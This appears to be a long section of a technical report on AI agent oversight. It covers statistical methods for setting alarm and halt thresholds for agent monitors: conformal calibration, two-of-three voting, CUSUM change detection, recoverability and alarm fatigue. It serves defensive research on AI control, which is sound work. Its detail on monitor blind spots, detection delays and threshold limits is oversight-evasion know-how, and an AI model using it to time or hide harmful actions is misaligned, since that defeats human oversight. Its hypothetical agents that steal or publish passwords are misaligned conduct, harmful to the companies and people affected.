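The table gives no catch or false-alarm rates for ST-WebAgentBench because Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. A 5% limit requires 59 such cases, according to a short calculation.

Suppose a company sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, and the monitor alarms on anything higher. Consider the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to fall below that score. Each does so with probability 95%, so all of them do with probability 0.95^m. For the company to be 95% confident, this must be no more than 5%:

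0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The stricter limit requires at least 59 cases and a 10% limit requires 29, so 23 cases were too few for either. With too few cases, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao rightly does not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

Counting false alarms by run rather than by action can greatly reduce the testing needed to certify a monitor. It takes about 30,000 independent actions to show that a monitor alarms on no more than one harmless action in 10,000, and the 200 actions in a single run aren't independent. Only 149 independent runs are needed to show that it halts no more than 2% of harmless runs.

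With the minimum number of harmless cases, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, so one unusual case can push it above most of the harmful scores. With more cases, the threshold can be set below the highest score. Gao's 5% threshold was the second-highest score among 100 cases for AgentDojo and the 12th-highest among 372 for LASR. The calculation uses only harmless cases, so it doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any harmful ones.

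### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average error rate within a limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used it for monitors that score a model's output step by step. With scores that rise as a run looks worse, and a limit of 2% of harmless runs, it works like this:

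1. Collect harmless runs that played no part in training the monitor, say 999 of them.
2. Record each run's highest score, because the monitor alarms as soon as any step crosses the threshold.
3. For each possible threshold, count the runs on which the monitor would have alarmed. Call this number k.
4. Calculate (k + 1)/(999 + 1), which treats one extra run as a false alarm.
5. Choose the lowest threshold for which the result is no more than 2%. Here, k can be at most 19.

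The extra run in step 4 stands for the next harmless run, whose score nobody knows yet. If it comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000. The monitor alarms on it only if it ranks in the top 20, which has a 2% chance of happening. Since the method uses the highest score from each run, it already accounts for how errors compound over many actions.

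The guarantee holds on average over the sets of runs the company might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is well above the limit. For a 5% limit, the method needs only 19 harmless runs, but if the threshold is set at the highest of 19 scores, there is a 38% chance that its false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen confidence. Gao's formula is meant to do the same, and at 95% confidence it would allow alarms on only 12 of the 999 runs. I am inclined to use the stricter version for halts, since a company normally sets its threshold once and then keeps using it.

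Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on solutions to math problems and on harmful conversations, and false alarms stayed within the limits. On the math problems, the single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complicated method, which trains a separate model for each step, caught more of them but much later.

The share of bad outputs the monitor caught depended mostly on the quality of the scores. It caught nearly all of them on a dataset its scoring model had been specially trained for, but fewer than 80% on conversations scored by a general safety classifier. On the math problems, with a limit of around 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions when it used scores from a dedicated checking model. It caught about half when it used the solving model's own confidence, which takes almost no compute.

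The guarantee assumes that old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails when the agents' work changes. Suppose a monitor halts 1% of harmless runs that edit documents and 10% of those that change databases. If 5% of runs change databases, it halts 1.45% overall, or about 145 a day. If the share rises to half, it halts 5.5%, or about 550 a day. More data from the earlier period would make the estimate of 1.45% more precise, but would not account for the change in work.

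Recent runs help, as do separate thresholds for different kinds of work. A company can also notice the change quickly without labeling anything. When harm is rare, nearly all halts are needless, so a jump from 145 halts a day to 550 means either the work has changed or something has gone badly wrong.

### Two votes out of three

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors face a similar problem when faulty sensors cause needless shutdowns, which engineers call spurious trips. A common way to prevent them is to install three sensors and shut down only when at least two detect a problem.

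The same rule can combine monitors by requiring at least two of three to alarm. If the monitors are independent and each alarms on a harmless run with probability a, the chance that at least two alarm is 3a²(1 − a) + a³. With a = 1%, this is about 0.03%. The same formula, with the miss rate in place of a, gives the chance that at least two miss a harmful run. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful runs, the combination misses 2.8%.

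| Rule for halting | Harmless runs halted | Needless halts a day | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 100 | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 297 | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 3 | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | one every 100 days | 27.1% |

Halting when two of three monitors raise an alarm misses fewer harmful runs and causes fewer needless halts than using a single monitor. Halting when any one of the three raises an alarm misses even fewer, but at these rates it is the better choice only if a harmful run is more than about 11,000 times as bad as a needless halt.

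A voting rule also needs to specify whether the alarms must fall on the same action or just in the same run. Suppose each monitor alarms on 0.1% of harmless actions, independently. If two monitors must alarm on the same action, the vote halts about six harmless runs a day. If they can alarm anywhere in the run, it halts nearly 870, because each monitor alarms at some point in 18% of harmless runs. But monitors that read different things may notice the same harm at different moments, so requiring alarms on the same action could miss a lot of harm. Requiring the two alarms to fall within, say, ten actions of each other is a reasonable compromise.

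All of these figures assume that the monitors err independently, which they don't if they share blind spots. Suppose half of each monitor's errors are shared with the other two, so that all three miss the same 5% of harmful runs and raise alarms on the same 0.5% of harmless ones. The vote then misses 5.8% of harmful runs instead of 2.8%, and causes about 51 needless halts a day instead of three. This is still better than using one monitor, but it loses much of the reduction in false alarms.

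Three copies of one model with the same instructions would probably share far more than half of their errors. Giving the monitors different inputs may not help much either. At the 10% setting on AgentDojo, Gao's text monitor and the monitor that added activations made identical decisions on all 38 unsafe cases. Some agreement was likely because both monitors used the text, but a vote between them would not have changed any of those decisions.

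### When one fault stops the fleet

If a single monitor can halt any run, a bad software update that makes it score everything highly will stop all 10,000 runs in the example fleet. Requiring two of three monitors to alarm before a run is halted limits the damage. If one monitor alarms on everything, an alarm from either of the others halts the run, so needless halts rise from three a day to about 200. A monitor that stops raising alarms is harder to notice, because needless halts fall. Both of the others must then alarm to halt a run, and the share of harmful runs missed rises from 2.8% to 19%. The company therefore needs a separate check that every monitor is still working.

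A rule that lets one alarm pause the whole fleet needs a far lower false-alarm rate than a rule that halts a single run. The example fleet completes 3.65 million runs a year, so limiting needless fleet-wide pauses to one a year would require a rate of about one in 3.65 million runs. Even the independent two-out-of-three vote would needlessly pause the fleet about three times a day.

It makes more sense to pause the fleet only after alarms on several runs close together. With three needless halts a day, ten in one hour would almost never happen by chance. Either many agents are misbehaving at once or the monitors have a common fault. The company shouldn't assume the monitors are at fault, since Hall and Thompson note that the agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts. Pausing the fleet is sensible in either case, because engineers can resume the runs if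 the monitors turn out to be broken.

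## How long to wait, and whether stopping still helps

The rule p > c/(c + L) compares halting an agent now with never halting it, but a monitor can usually read one more action and decide again. Waiting improves the evidence, but the agent may do harm in the meantime. A company can measure the delay as the number of actions between the point where a run turns harmful and the halt.

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and much of the early work on it concerned factories. A machine runs properly until a fault develops, and an inspector who sees only noisy measurements has to detect it quickly without stopping the line for false alarms. Similarly, an agent may work normally until it reads a malicious instruction or hits an obstacle, after which the monitor's suspicion scores for its actions are somewhat higher on average.

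### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the monitor in the example fleet scores each action. Scores follow a bell curve centered on 30 while the agent behaves and on 40 once it has turned harmful, both with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap so much that a single score is weak evidence either way. If the monitor judged each action alone and could raise only one false alarm per 10,000 actions, its threshold would have to be about 67. Only about one harmful action in 300 would score that high, and a run has 200 actions, so the monitor would miss most harmful runs.

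A monitor does much better by adding scores up. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that adds the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio to a running sum and stops when the sum crosses an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

With the two bell curves, each action adds (score − 35)/10 to the sum. A score of 45 adds 1 and a score of 25 subtracts 1. The sum is measured in nats, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7.

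Wald's test suits runs that are harmful or harmless from the start. An agent that behaves for 100 actions builds up a sum of about −50, and if it then turned harmful, it would take another 118 actions or so to bring the sum up to 9.2. The statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 by never letting the sum fall below zero. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, works like this:

1. Start the total at zero.
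2. Score the next action, subtract 35 and divide by 10.
3. Add the result to the total.
4. If the total is negative, set it back to zero.
5. If the total has reached the threshold, raise the alarm. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If the first five actions score 28, 47, 33, 52 and 41, the total goes to 0, 1.2, 1.0, 2.7 and 3.3. For other kinds of score, step 2 uses the general form of the log-likelihood ratio. If f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of scores before and after the change, the total after action n is:

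Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)))

### What fewer false alarms cost in delay

Let γ be the average number of actions between false alarms when nothing is wrong, and let D be the average evidence, in nats, that each action yields after the change. (D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions.) A threshold of ln γ keeps false alarms at least γ actions apart on average. After the change the total climbs by about D per action, so:

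delay ≈ ln γ / D

Lorden (1971) proposed in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* that a detection rule be judged by its delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries* that he proved CUSUM is as fast as any rule can be by this standard when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any given false-alarm limit, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024).

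In the example, D is 0.5 nats per action. The table applies the formula to the fleet, with one action every ten seconds.

| Actions between false alarms | Needless halts a day | Average delay in actions | Average delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,800 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | about 200 | 18 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | about 20 | 23 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2 | 28 | 4.6 |

Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, a company can cut needless halts from 200 a day to two by waiting nine or ten more actions. The formula slightly overestimates the delays, giving 18 and 28 actions where a more exact calculation for bell-curve scores gives about 15 and 24. These are averages, though, and at a threshold of 9.2 roughly one harmful run in ten would continue for more than 30 actions.

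More informative scores shorten the delay proportionally. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up. It estimates about 3.5 nats of information per token, which implies a delay of at least 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens. Halting would be impractical with that many false alarms, but at one per 5 million tokens the formula still gives a minimum delay of only 4.4 tokens. The estimate probably doesn't hold that far into the tail, where a few unusual but harmless tokens determine the false-alarm rate.

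### When ten more actions matter

Suppose a harmful run does five units of damage per action, so that 200 actions do 1,000. With one harmful run a day and false alarms 10,000 actions apart, the fleet loses about 290 units a day, counting both the needless halts and the damage done during the delay. It loses 135 if false alarms are 100,000 actions apart, and 140 if they are a million apart. Waiting ten more actions adds little damage in a run like this, which might be an agent spoiling files under version control or wasting computing time.

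If the agent does the same 1,000 units of damage in only ten actions, most alarms come too late to prevent any of it, whichever row of the table the company picks. Some of the worst harms take only one action, such as deleting a database that has no backup, sending a payment or publishing a password. Evidence from later actions comes too late to prevent these.

However, the delay is counted from the first action that looks different, which may come well before the damage. An agent that spends 30 actions looking for a password before using one leaves enough time for a detector that takes 18 actions on average. If the deletion is only the agent's second odd action, the detector has almost no evidence before it happens.

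Before an irreversible action, the monitor can't wait for more evidence without letting the harm happen, so the original comparison of the probability of harm with c/(c + L) is the right one. *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (Shiryaev, 1963) showed that tracking the probability that the change has already happened gives the shortest average delay for a set probability of false alarm. Tracking that probability requires an estimate of how often runs turn harmful, which CUSUM doesn't need. A company could reasonably use CUSUM for harm that builds up slowly and check the probability of harm before every deletion, payment or public post, when blocking the action may be enough.

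### What breaks the theory on agents

The formula assumes that successive scores are independent and that the distribution of scores from harmful behavior is known in advance. Neither assumption is quite true of agents. If harmful actions in the example averaged 35 instead of 40, the total would have no upward drift after the change, and the average delay at a threshold of 9.2 would rise from about 18 actions to about 108.

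Agents also work at very different speeds. Some monitors let their score decay over time, at a rate set in seconds, so that old trouble counts for less. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested such a monitor by replaying the records of 20 coding runs at nine speeds each. The monitor scored how much the agent appeared to be struggling, with a half-life of 150 seconds, and raised an alarm whenever the score was 0.7 or more.

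At one second or less per action, the score crossed the threshold in all 20 runs and stayed above it, with a median of 18 alarms per run. At 60 seconds it crossed in one run, and at 150 seconds or more in none. The agents took the same actions each time. At one second per action the score loses less than 1% between actions, so it accumulates. At 60 seconds it loses 24%, so it rarely builds up enough to cross the threshold. At the example fleet's ten seconds per action, whether it crosses depends on the run.

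In five live debugging runs, a small, fast model took a median of 1.5 seconds between actions, which is within the range that triggers constant alarms. Modgil has since narrowed the claim because a later comparison found that frontier models in a production system acted more slowly. In their shorter sessions, the score never reached its maximum.

A CUSUM that counted errors per action gave identical alarms at every speed because it ignores time. But it added 0.9 to its total for each error, subtracted 0.1 for each action without one, and alarmed at 1.0. Two failed commands within nine actions of each other are enough to set it off, and coding agents often have that many while doing useful work. Modgil also tried alarming only when the time-based score first crossed the threshold, and again only after it had fallen below 0.5 and risen back to the threshold. That reduced the alarms to between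 zero and three per run, but they did not match when people would have interrupted.

People may not agree on when to step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), an earlier paper by Modgil, three people read the same 56 actions from one coding run, with the same instructions, and marked where they would step in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and six were marked by exactly two, compared with about four expected from random marking. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.047.

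This is only one run, and the agent was struggling with a bug rather than about to hurt anyone. People would probably agree more about when to interrupt a command that deletes customer records. Still, a company shouldn't tune a monitor's timing to one reviewer's opinion. It is safer to record when the harm happened and count how many actions before or after it the monitor raised the alarm.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

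A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm on any harmless run that goes on long enough. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead limits the chance of a false alarm in an entire run, however long the run lasts and however often the monitor checks.

Their monitor is for machines such as robots and drones. It relies on a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state of the machine. That number should not rise on average while the machine's safety argument holds. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and, at each step, multiplies it by 1 + λ × (the rise in the barrier). The factor λ is like the size of a bet that the barrier will rise, and the monitor must set it before the rise is measured. With λ at 4, a rise of 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.2.

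If the barrier doesn't rise on average, these bets can't make money on average either. By Ville's inequality, the evidence then has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50, and more generally at most a chance α of ever reaching 1/α. To keep false alarms to at most 2% of runs, a company sets the threshold at 50, which 22 such rises in a row would reach. The monitor doesn't need earlier runs for calibration.

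An alarm means that the safety argument no longer fits the machine's behavior, but it doesn't predict harm. The evidence value can also shrink far below 1 during a long harmless stretch, so a late change may take longer to detect than it would with CUSUM. Using the method on a language-model agent would require a score that provably doesn't drift upward in harmless runs, which is hard to achieve because ordinary tasks often get messier toward the end.

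### The last moment at which a run can recover

So far, an earlier alarm has always counted as better, which assumes that stopping the agent helps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this assumption on simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of each run every eight or ten steps, then replayed the run from those saved states. In each replay, the robot either continued or first went through a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go of whatever it is holding, pulls back and settles. They ran 128,340 of these replays from 1,562 original runs, of which 262 had failed.

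A moment counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there is at least 50%. The last such moment in a run is its recoverability horizon. In one of the main tests, only 14 of the 66 failed runs had a recoverable moment if the robot simply continued, compared with 34 if it could also use the recovery script. The typical horizon was step 44 of 220 among the 14, and step 64 with the script available.

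So the time available for a useful alarm depends on what happens after it. The script didn't always help. With a second robot model, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable whether the robot continued or the script ran. In two tests with deliberately weakened robots, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 of 51 in one, and from 51 to 41 of 87 in the other.

When the robots simply continued, every monitor in the study alarmed after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. But in the tests of the first robot model, alarms at random moments also came after the horizon about 73% of the time, because the horizon usually came early.

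### The false-alarm rate at which stopping breaks even

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also worked out when it pays to stop a robot and start again. In slightly simplified notation, stopping on an alarm beats never stopping if the false-alarm rate by run is below:

f* = b/(1 − b) × d × s/w

Here b is the share of runs that fail, and d is the share of those failures on which the monitor raises an alarm. The saving s is the running cost avoided by stopping a failing run early, and w is the extra cost of stopping a good run, including the reset and a fresh attempt.

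For their simplest monitor, which alarmed when the arm had made no progress for a while, b was 13.7% and d was 87.9%. They measured losses in resets and assumed that a typical successful run was equivalent to a tenth of a reset. Stopping a failing run then saved about 0.09 resets and stopping a good one wasted about 1.24, so the break-even false-alarm rate was 1.01%. They had set the monitor's threshold to give 5% false alarms, but it gave 7.25% on new runs. Using the monitor was therefore worse than never stopping the robot.

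Even an ideal detector, which recognized every failure at the first step, would have helped only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit that ranged from 2.0% to 3.3% across the main tests. No real monitor did better than never stopping in any of 15 comparisons, although the same monitors got favorable results in 61 of 75 assessments using the usual measures of detection and timing. When thresholds were set to minimize cost, five of eight configurations never raised an alarm.

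One reason is that the failures cost little. In all 262, the robot ran out of time at step 220, which at these prices costs less than a quarter as much as a reset. The conclusion also depends on how common failures are. One monitor saved money in three of six tests with weakened robots, which failed more often.

Restarting can be worthwhile when an agent works on software and a fresh attempt needs no physical reset. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system by Wang and colleagues that stops unpromising runs early and restarts them, which used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens at a false-positive rate of 5%. But if a monitor has only learned to recognize hard tasks, the new attempt will face the same difficulty. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes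 the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts.

### Good predictions and bad interventions

Two studies of language-model agents cited by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that predicting a failure does not guarantee being able to prevent it. In one, Vasudev and colleagues use two rates to explain why their accurate critic model made one agent so much worse. The recovery rate r is the share of tasks that would have failed but succeed because of the interruption, and the disruption rate d is the share of tasks that would have succeeded but fail because of it. Interrupting helps only if the agent's failure rate is greater than d/(r + d). This is the halt rule with d in place of c and r in place of L.

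In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued about 12% of its failures and ruined about 56% of its successes. At those rates, interrupting helps only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time, and it would hurt one that usually succeeds. This agent's failure rate was above the threshold, so the rule predicted a gain, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best method raised the success rate by 2.8 points.

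A better critic wouldn't have changed much. Even with perfect foresight, interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have added just 4 to 8 points on a set of research questions. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11. Nearly all the damage on those questions came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already right. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot before turning interruptions on, and not interrupting the first steps. That is sensible for protecting an agent's work, but a company can't leave the first two steps uninterrupted if either could be a payment.

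Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why the predictions don't help in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They also used simulated household tasks, and replayed runs from the same moment with three choices: continue, hand over to an expert or quit. When the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. The expert could still save the task in the first group, but nobody could in the second. The failure score was just as high in both groups, so no threshold on it could separate them.

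Calibration doesn't fix this. A standard correction cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the corrected score were no better, because the correction leaves the runs in the same order. With everything else the same, training the monitor to predict how well the intervention would turn out cut the average loss, compared with the best available choice, from 0.51 to 0.09.

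In a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert, the paper's best controller handed over on 35% of tasks, compared with 48% for a controller based on failure scores, and 45% of tasks succeeded, compared with 37%. However, the scoring penalized failure as heavily as it rewarded success, and an agent that quit every task immediately would have scored nearly as well. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems.

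For halts, L should be the harm that stopping the agent can still prevent. Suppose two runs are each 90% likely to be harmful. In the first, the agent has copied a password but not yet sent it anywhere. In the second, the agent published a password 20 actions ago and has gone back to routine work. Halting the first run may prevent nearly all the harm. In the second, changing the password is far more urgent than stopping the agent.

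All three studies measure lost work but not harm to outsiders, so their warnings against intervening don't carry over directly. In the example fleet, harmful runs are about 1,400 times rarer than failures were in the main robot test, but stopping one in time prevents 999 times as much loss as a needless halt causes. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful runs therefore breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 8%, compared with 1% for the robots. If half of those catches come after the damage, the break-even rate falls to 4%.

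### Halting at the next safe point

A halt can itself do damage if it leaves a job half done. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, and the monitor's score crosses the threshold after the agent has switched off the old database but before it has switched on the new one. Stopping there would leave the company's website down until an engineer finished the move. Ten actions later, the new database would be running and a halt would do very little damage.

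The company could let the agent continue to that safe point. Let k be the extra harm caused by stopping immediately, and H the harm that a harmful agent could do before it gets there. Waiting is better when k is greater than pH. If the outage would do 20 units of harm and the agent could do 1,000 in those ten actions, the company should wait if p is below 2% and stop the agent immediately if it is higher. The monitor therefore has two thresholds. It halts a run at the next safe point when p passes 0.1%, and immediately when p passes 2%.

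Blocking some actions makes waiting safer. If the monitor refuses all deletions, payments and outgoing messages until the safe point, and this cuts H to 100 units, waiting is worthwhile up to a probability of 20%. Blocking only works if the agent can reach the safe point without the blocked actions, and if the company limits how many actions the agent may take to get there.

Alternatively, a fixed script could do the tidying up, so the company doesn't have to rely on an agent it has just decided to stop. *RESCUE* used a recovery script this way, keeping the robot's own model idle until the script had finished. Since that script made things worse in some tests, a company should try its own script on ordinary runs before using it in an emergency.

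Waiting for a safe point adds to the delay in detection. If safe points come every 20 actions, an agent takes about ten more actions on average to reach one. That is slightly more than the delay added by cutting false alarms from one per 10,000 actions to one per million. It is better to design the work so that safe points come often. Databases allow this by grouping changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or not at all. If the agent makes its changes in transactions, the monitor can halt it at any moment and the database will discard the unfinished one.

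## Alarm fatigue and the worth of a flag

A flag prevents harm only if somebody acts on it in time. The calculations so far have assumed a value for the probability of this, the response probability q, and they gave very different halt thresholds at 0.9 and at 0.1. Few studies have tried to measure q for people who oversee AI agents. Hospitals have a much longer record of the same problem. Their bedside monitors sound an alarm whenever a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range, and most of these alarms need no action. Staff who have heard many of them may respond to later ones more slowly or less often, which is called alarm fatigue.

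### Hundreds of alarms per bed per day

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

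One patient with weak heart signals caused 45% of the checked alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate just above the standard limit of 130. Each condition set off its own alarm, and because nobody adjusted the settings, the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

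True alarms often needed no action either. The monitors correctly detected 502 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, but 334 of them were in one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. An agent monitor's flag can also be correct but unhelpful, when the command is risky but the run would have done no harm.

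In *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counts 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Staff had wrongly turned alarms off in 36 of the 98. In one 2010 case, a man's racing heart and falling blood oxygen set off alarms in intensive care, and staff responded an hour later, after he had stopped breathing. The counts are evidence that ignored alarms kill people, but they can't give a rate because hospitals mostly report such events voluntarily.

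### How long nurses take to respond

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they measured how long a nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. Among alarms about patients' conditions, only 12.9% needed action in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward.

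| Unit | Needless alarms in previous two hours | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | 95% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 25.1 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 26.0 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 33.1 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 28.9 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 63.2 min |
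| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 69.5 min |

These times show that q depends on the deadline. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts requires a response within 30 minutes. Ward nurses who had heard few needless alarms responded within that time more than 95% of the time, while those who had heard 80 or more did so between half and three-quarters of the time. Both groups responded within ten minutes about half the time. Only the slowest responses on the ward got slower, so a company that tracked only its median response time would miss this effect.

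The study was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were. A nurse might also have good reason to respond slowly to alarms from a patient whose sensor has been slipping off all morning.

HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes a larger 2017 study by the same group, which covered 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 100 children. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the average response took 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how long nurses took to respond. But responses did slow over a shift, from about 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth, and nurses with less than a year's experience responded about twice as fast as the rest. Alarm fatigue that builds up over a shift or a career could explain both results, but ordinary tiredness would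 explain the first equally well, and experienced nurses may respond more slowly because they know which alarms can wait.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that more frequent alarms only very slightly delayed staff in confirming the most serious ones. They logged 396,011 alarms in three Swedish departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. In the two busier departments, which had an alarm about every 30 seconds, the results imply that doubling the number of alarms would add about one second to the high-severity time and 25 seconds to the low-severity time. Confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone looked at the patient, though.

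Researchers still have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out, and no good estimate of how strongly the number of alarms affects it. The hospital evidence suggests that many needless alarms can make the slowest responses much slower, at least for alarms that don't look urgent.

### Removing alarms on a Boston ward

If needless alarms lower q, removing them should raise it. Deborah Whalen and colleagues tried this at Boston Medical Center on a heart ward where 28 monitored patients set off more than 12,500 audible alarms a day. According to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014), the hospital silenced alarms that clinicians judged insignificant, standardized the default settings and required staff to respond to every alarm that still sounded. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and the ward had no incident reports involving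 heart alarms afterwards.

In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's head of clinical engineering says that staff also responded to more of the remaining alarms because all of them needed action. A company would want the same result from raising its flag threshold. However, this result comes from one ward with no comparison group, and the hospital began requiring staff to respond at the same time as it removed the other alarms, so either change could have caused the improvement.

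Delaying alarms briefly can also prevent many of them. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so a half-minute delay would have prevented most of them. An agent monitor can also delay its flags where harm builds up slowly.

### Matching the response to the alarm's reliability

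Laboratory experiments can vary how often an alarm is right while holding everything else constant. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly half of the alarms when half were true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

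Exact matching would make flags useless under the figures used earlier, where a flag loses 0.1 units, a needless halt loses 1 and a timely halt saves 999. If a share v of flags is correct, people who match exactly respond to the same share, so each flag saves v × v × 999 units on average. That exceeds the 0.1 units lost only when v is above 1%, whereas halting is worthwhile from 0.1%. Halting would also save more than flagging whenever v is above 0.1%.

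People probably don't match this closely when true alarms are very rare. Only 1% of alarms on the children's ward needed action, yet nurses eventually responded to nearly all of them. A nurse who ignores 99 alarms in 100 may lose a patient, whereas a laboratory participant who misses an alarm loses only a few points. Still, the experiments show that people take account of how often an alarm has been right, and a better monitor can't always fix that. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector often gives mostly false warnings.

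Psychologists distinguish two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on as normal while it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) sets out the expected pattern, which goes back to Joachim Meyer: false alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) found that misses reduced only reliance but false alarms reduced both, apparently because people who stop believing an alarm start checking the raw data themselves. In other experiments, each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance.

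With agents, staff also see false alarms far more often than misses. In the example fleet, a run that the monitor doesn't flag is harmless at least 99.99% of the time, because that is the share of all runs that are harmless. Staff will come to rely on the absence of a flag, and they will rarely learn otherwise from a miss, since many misses go unnoticed. False alarms occur every day, so a team will judge its monitor almost entirely by them, even if misses do most of the damage.

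### Controllers who kept responding

The best evidence that false alarms don't always wear people down comes from air traffic control. Controllers get a conflict alert when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that 62% of these alerts were a nuisance at US en-route centers, which handle aircraft between airports.

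Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft came too close together no more often there. Controllers had often begun to move the aircraft before the alert appeared.

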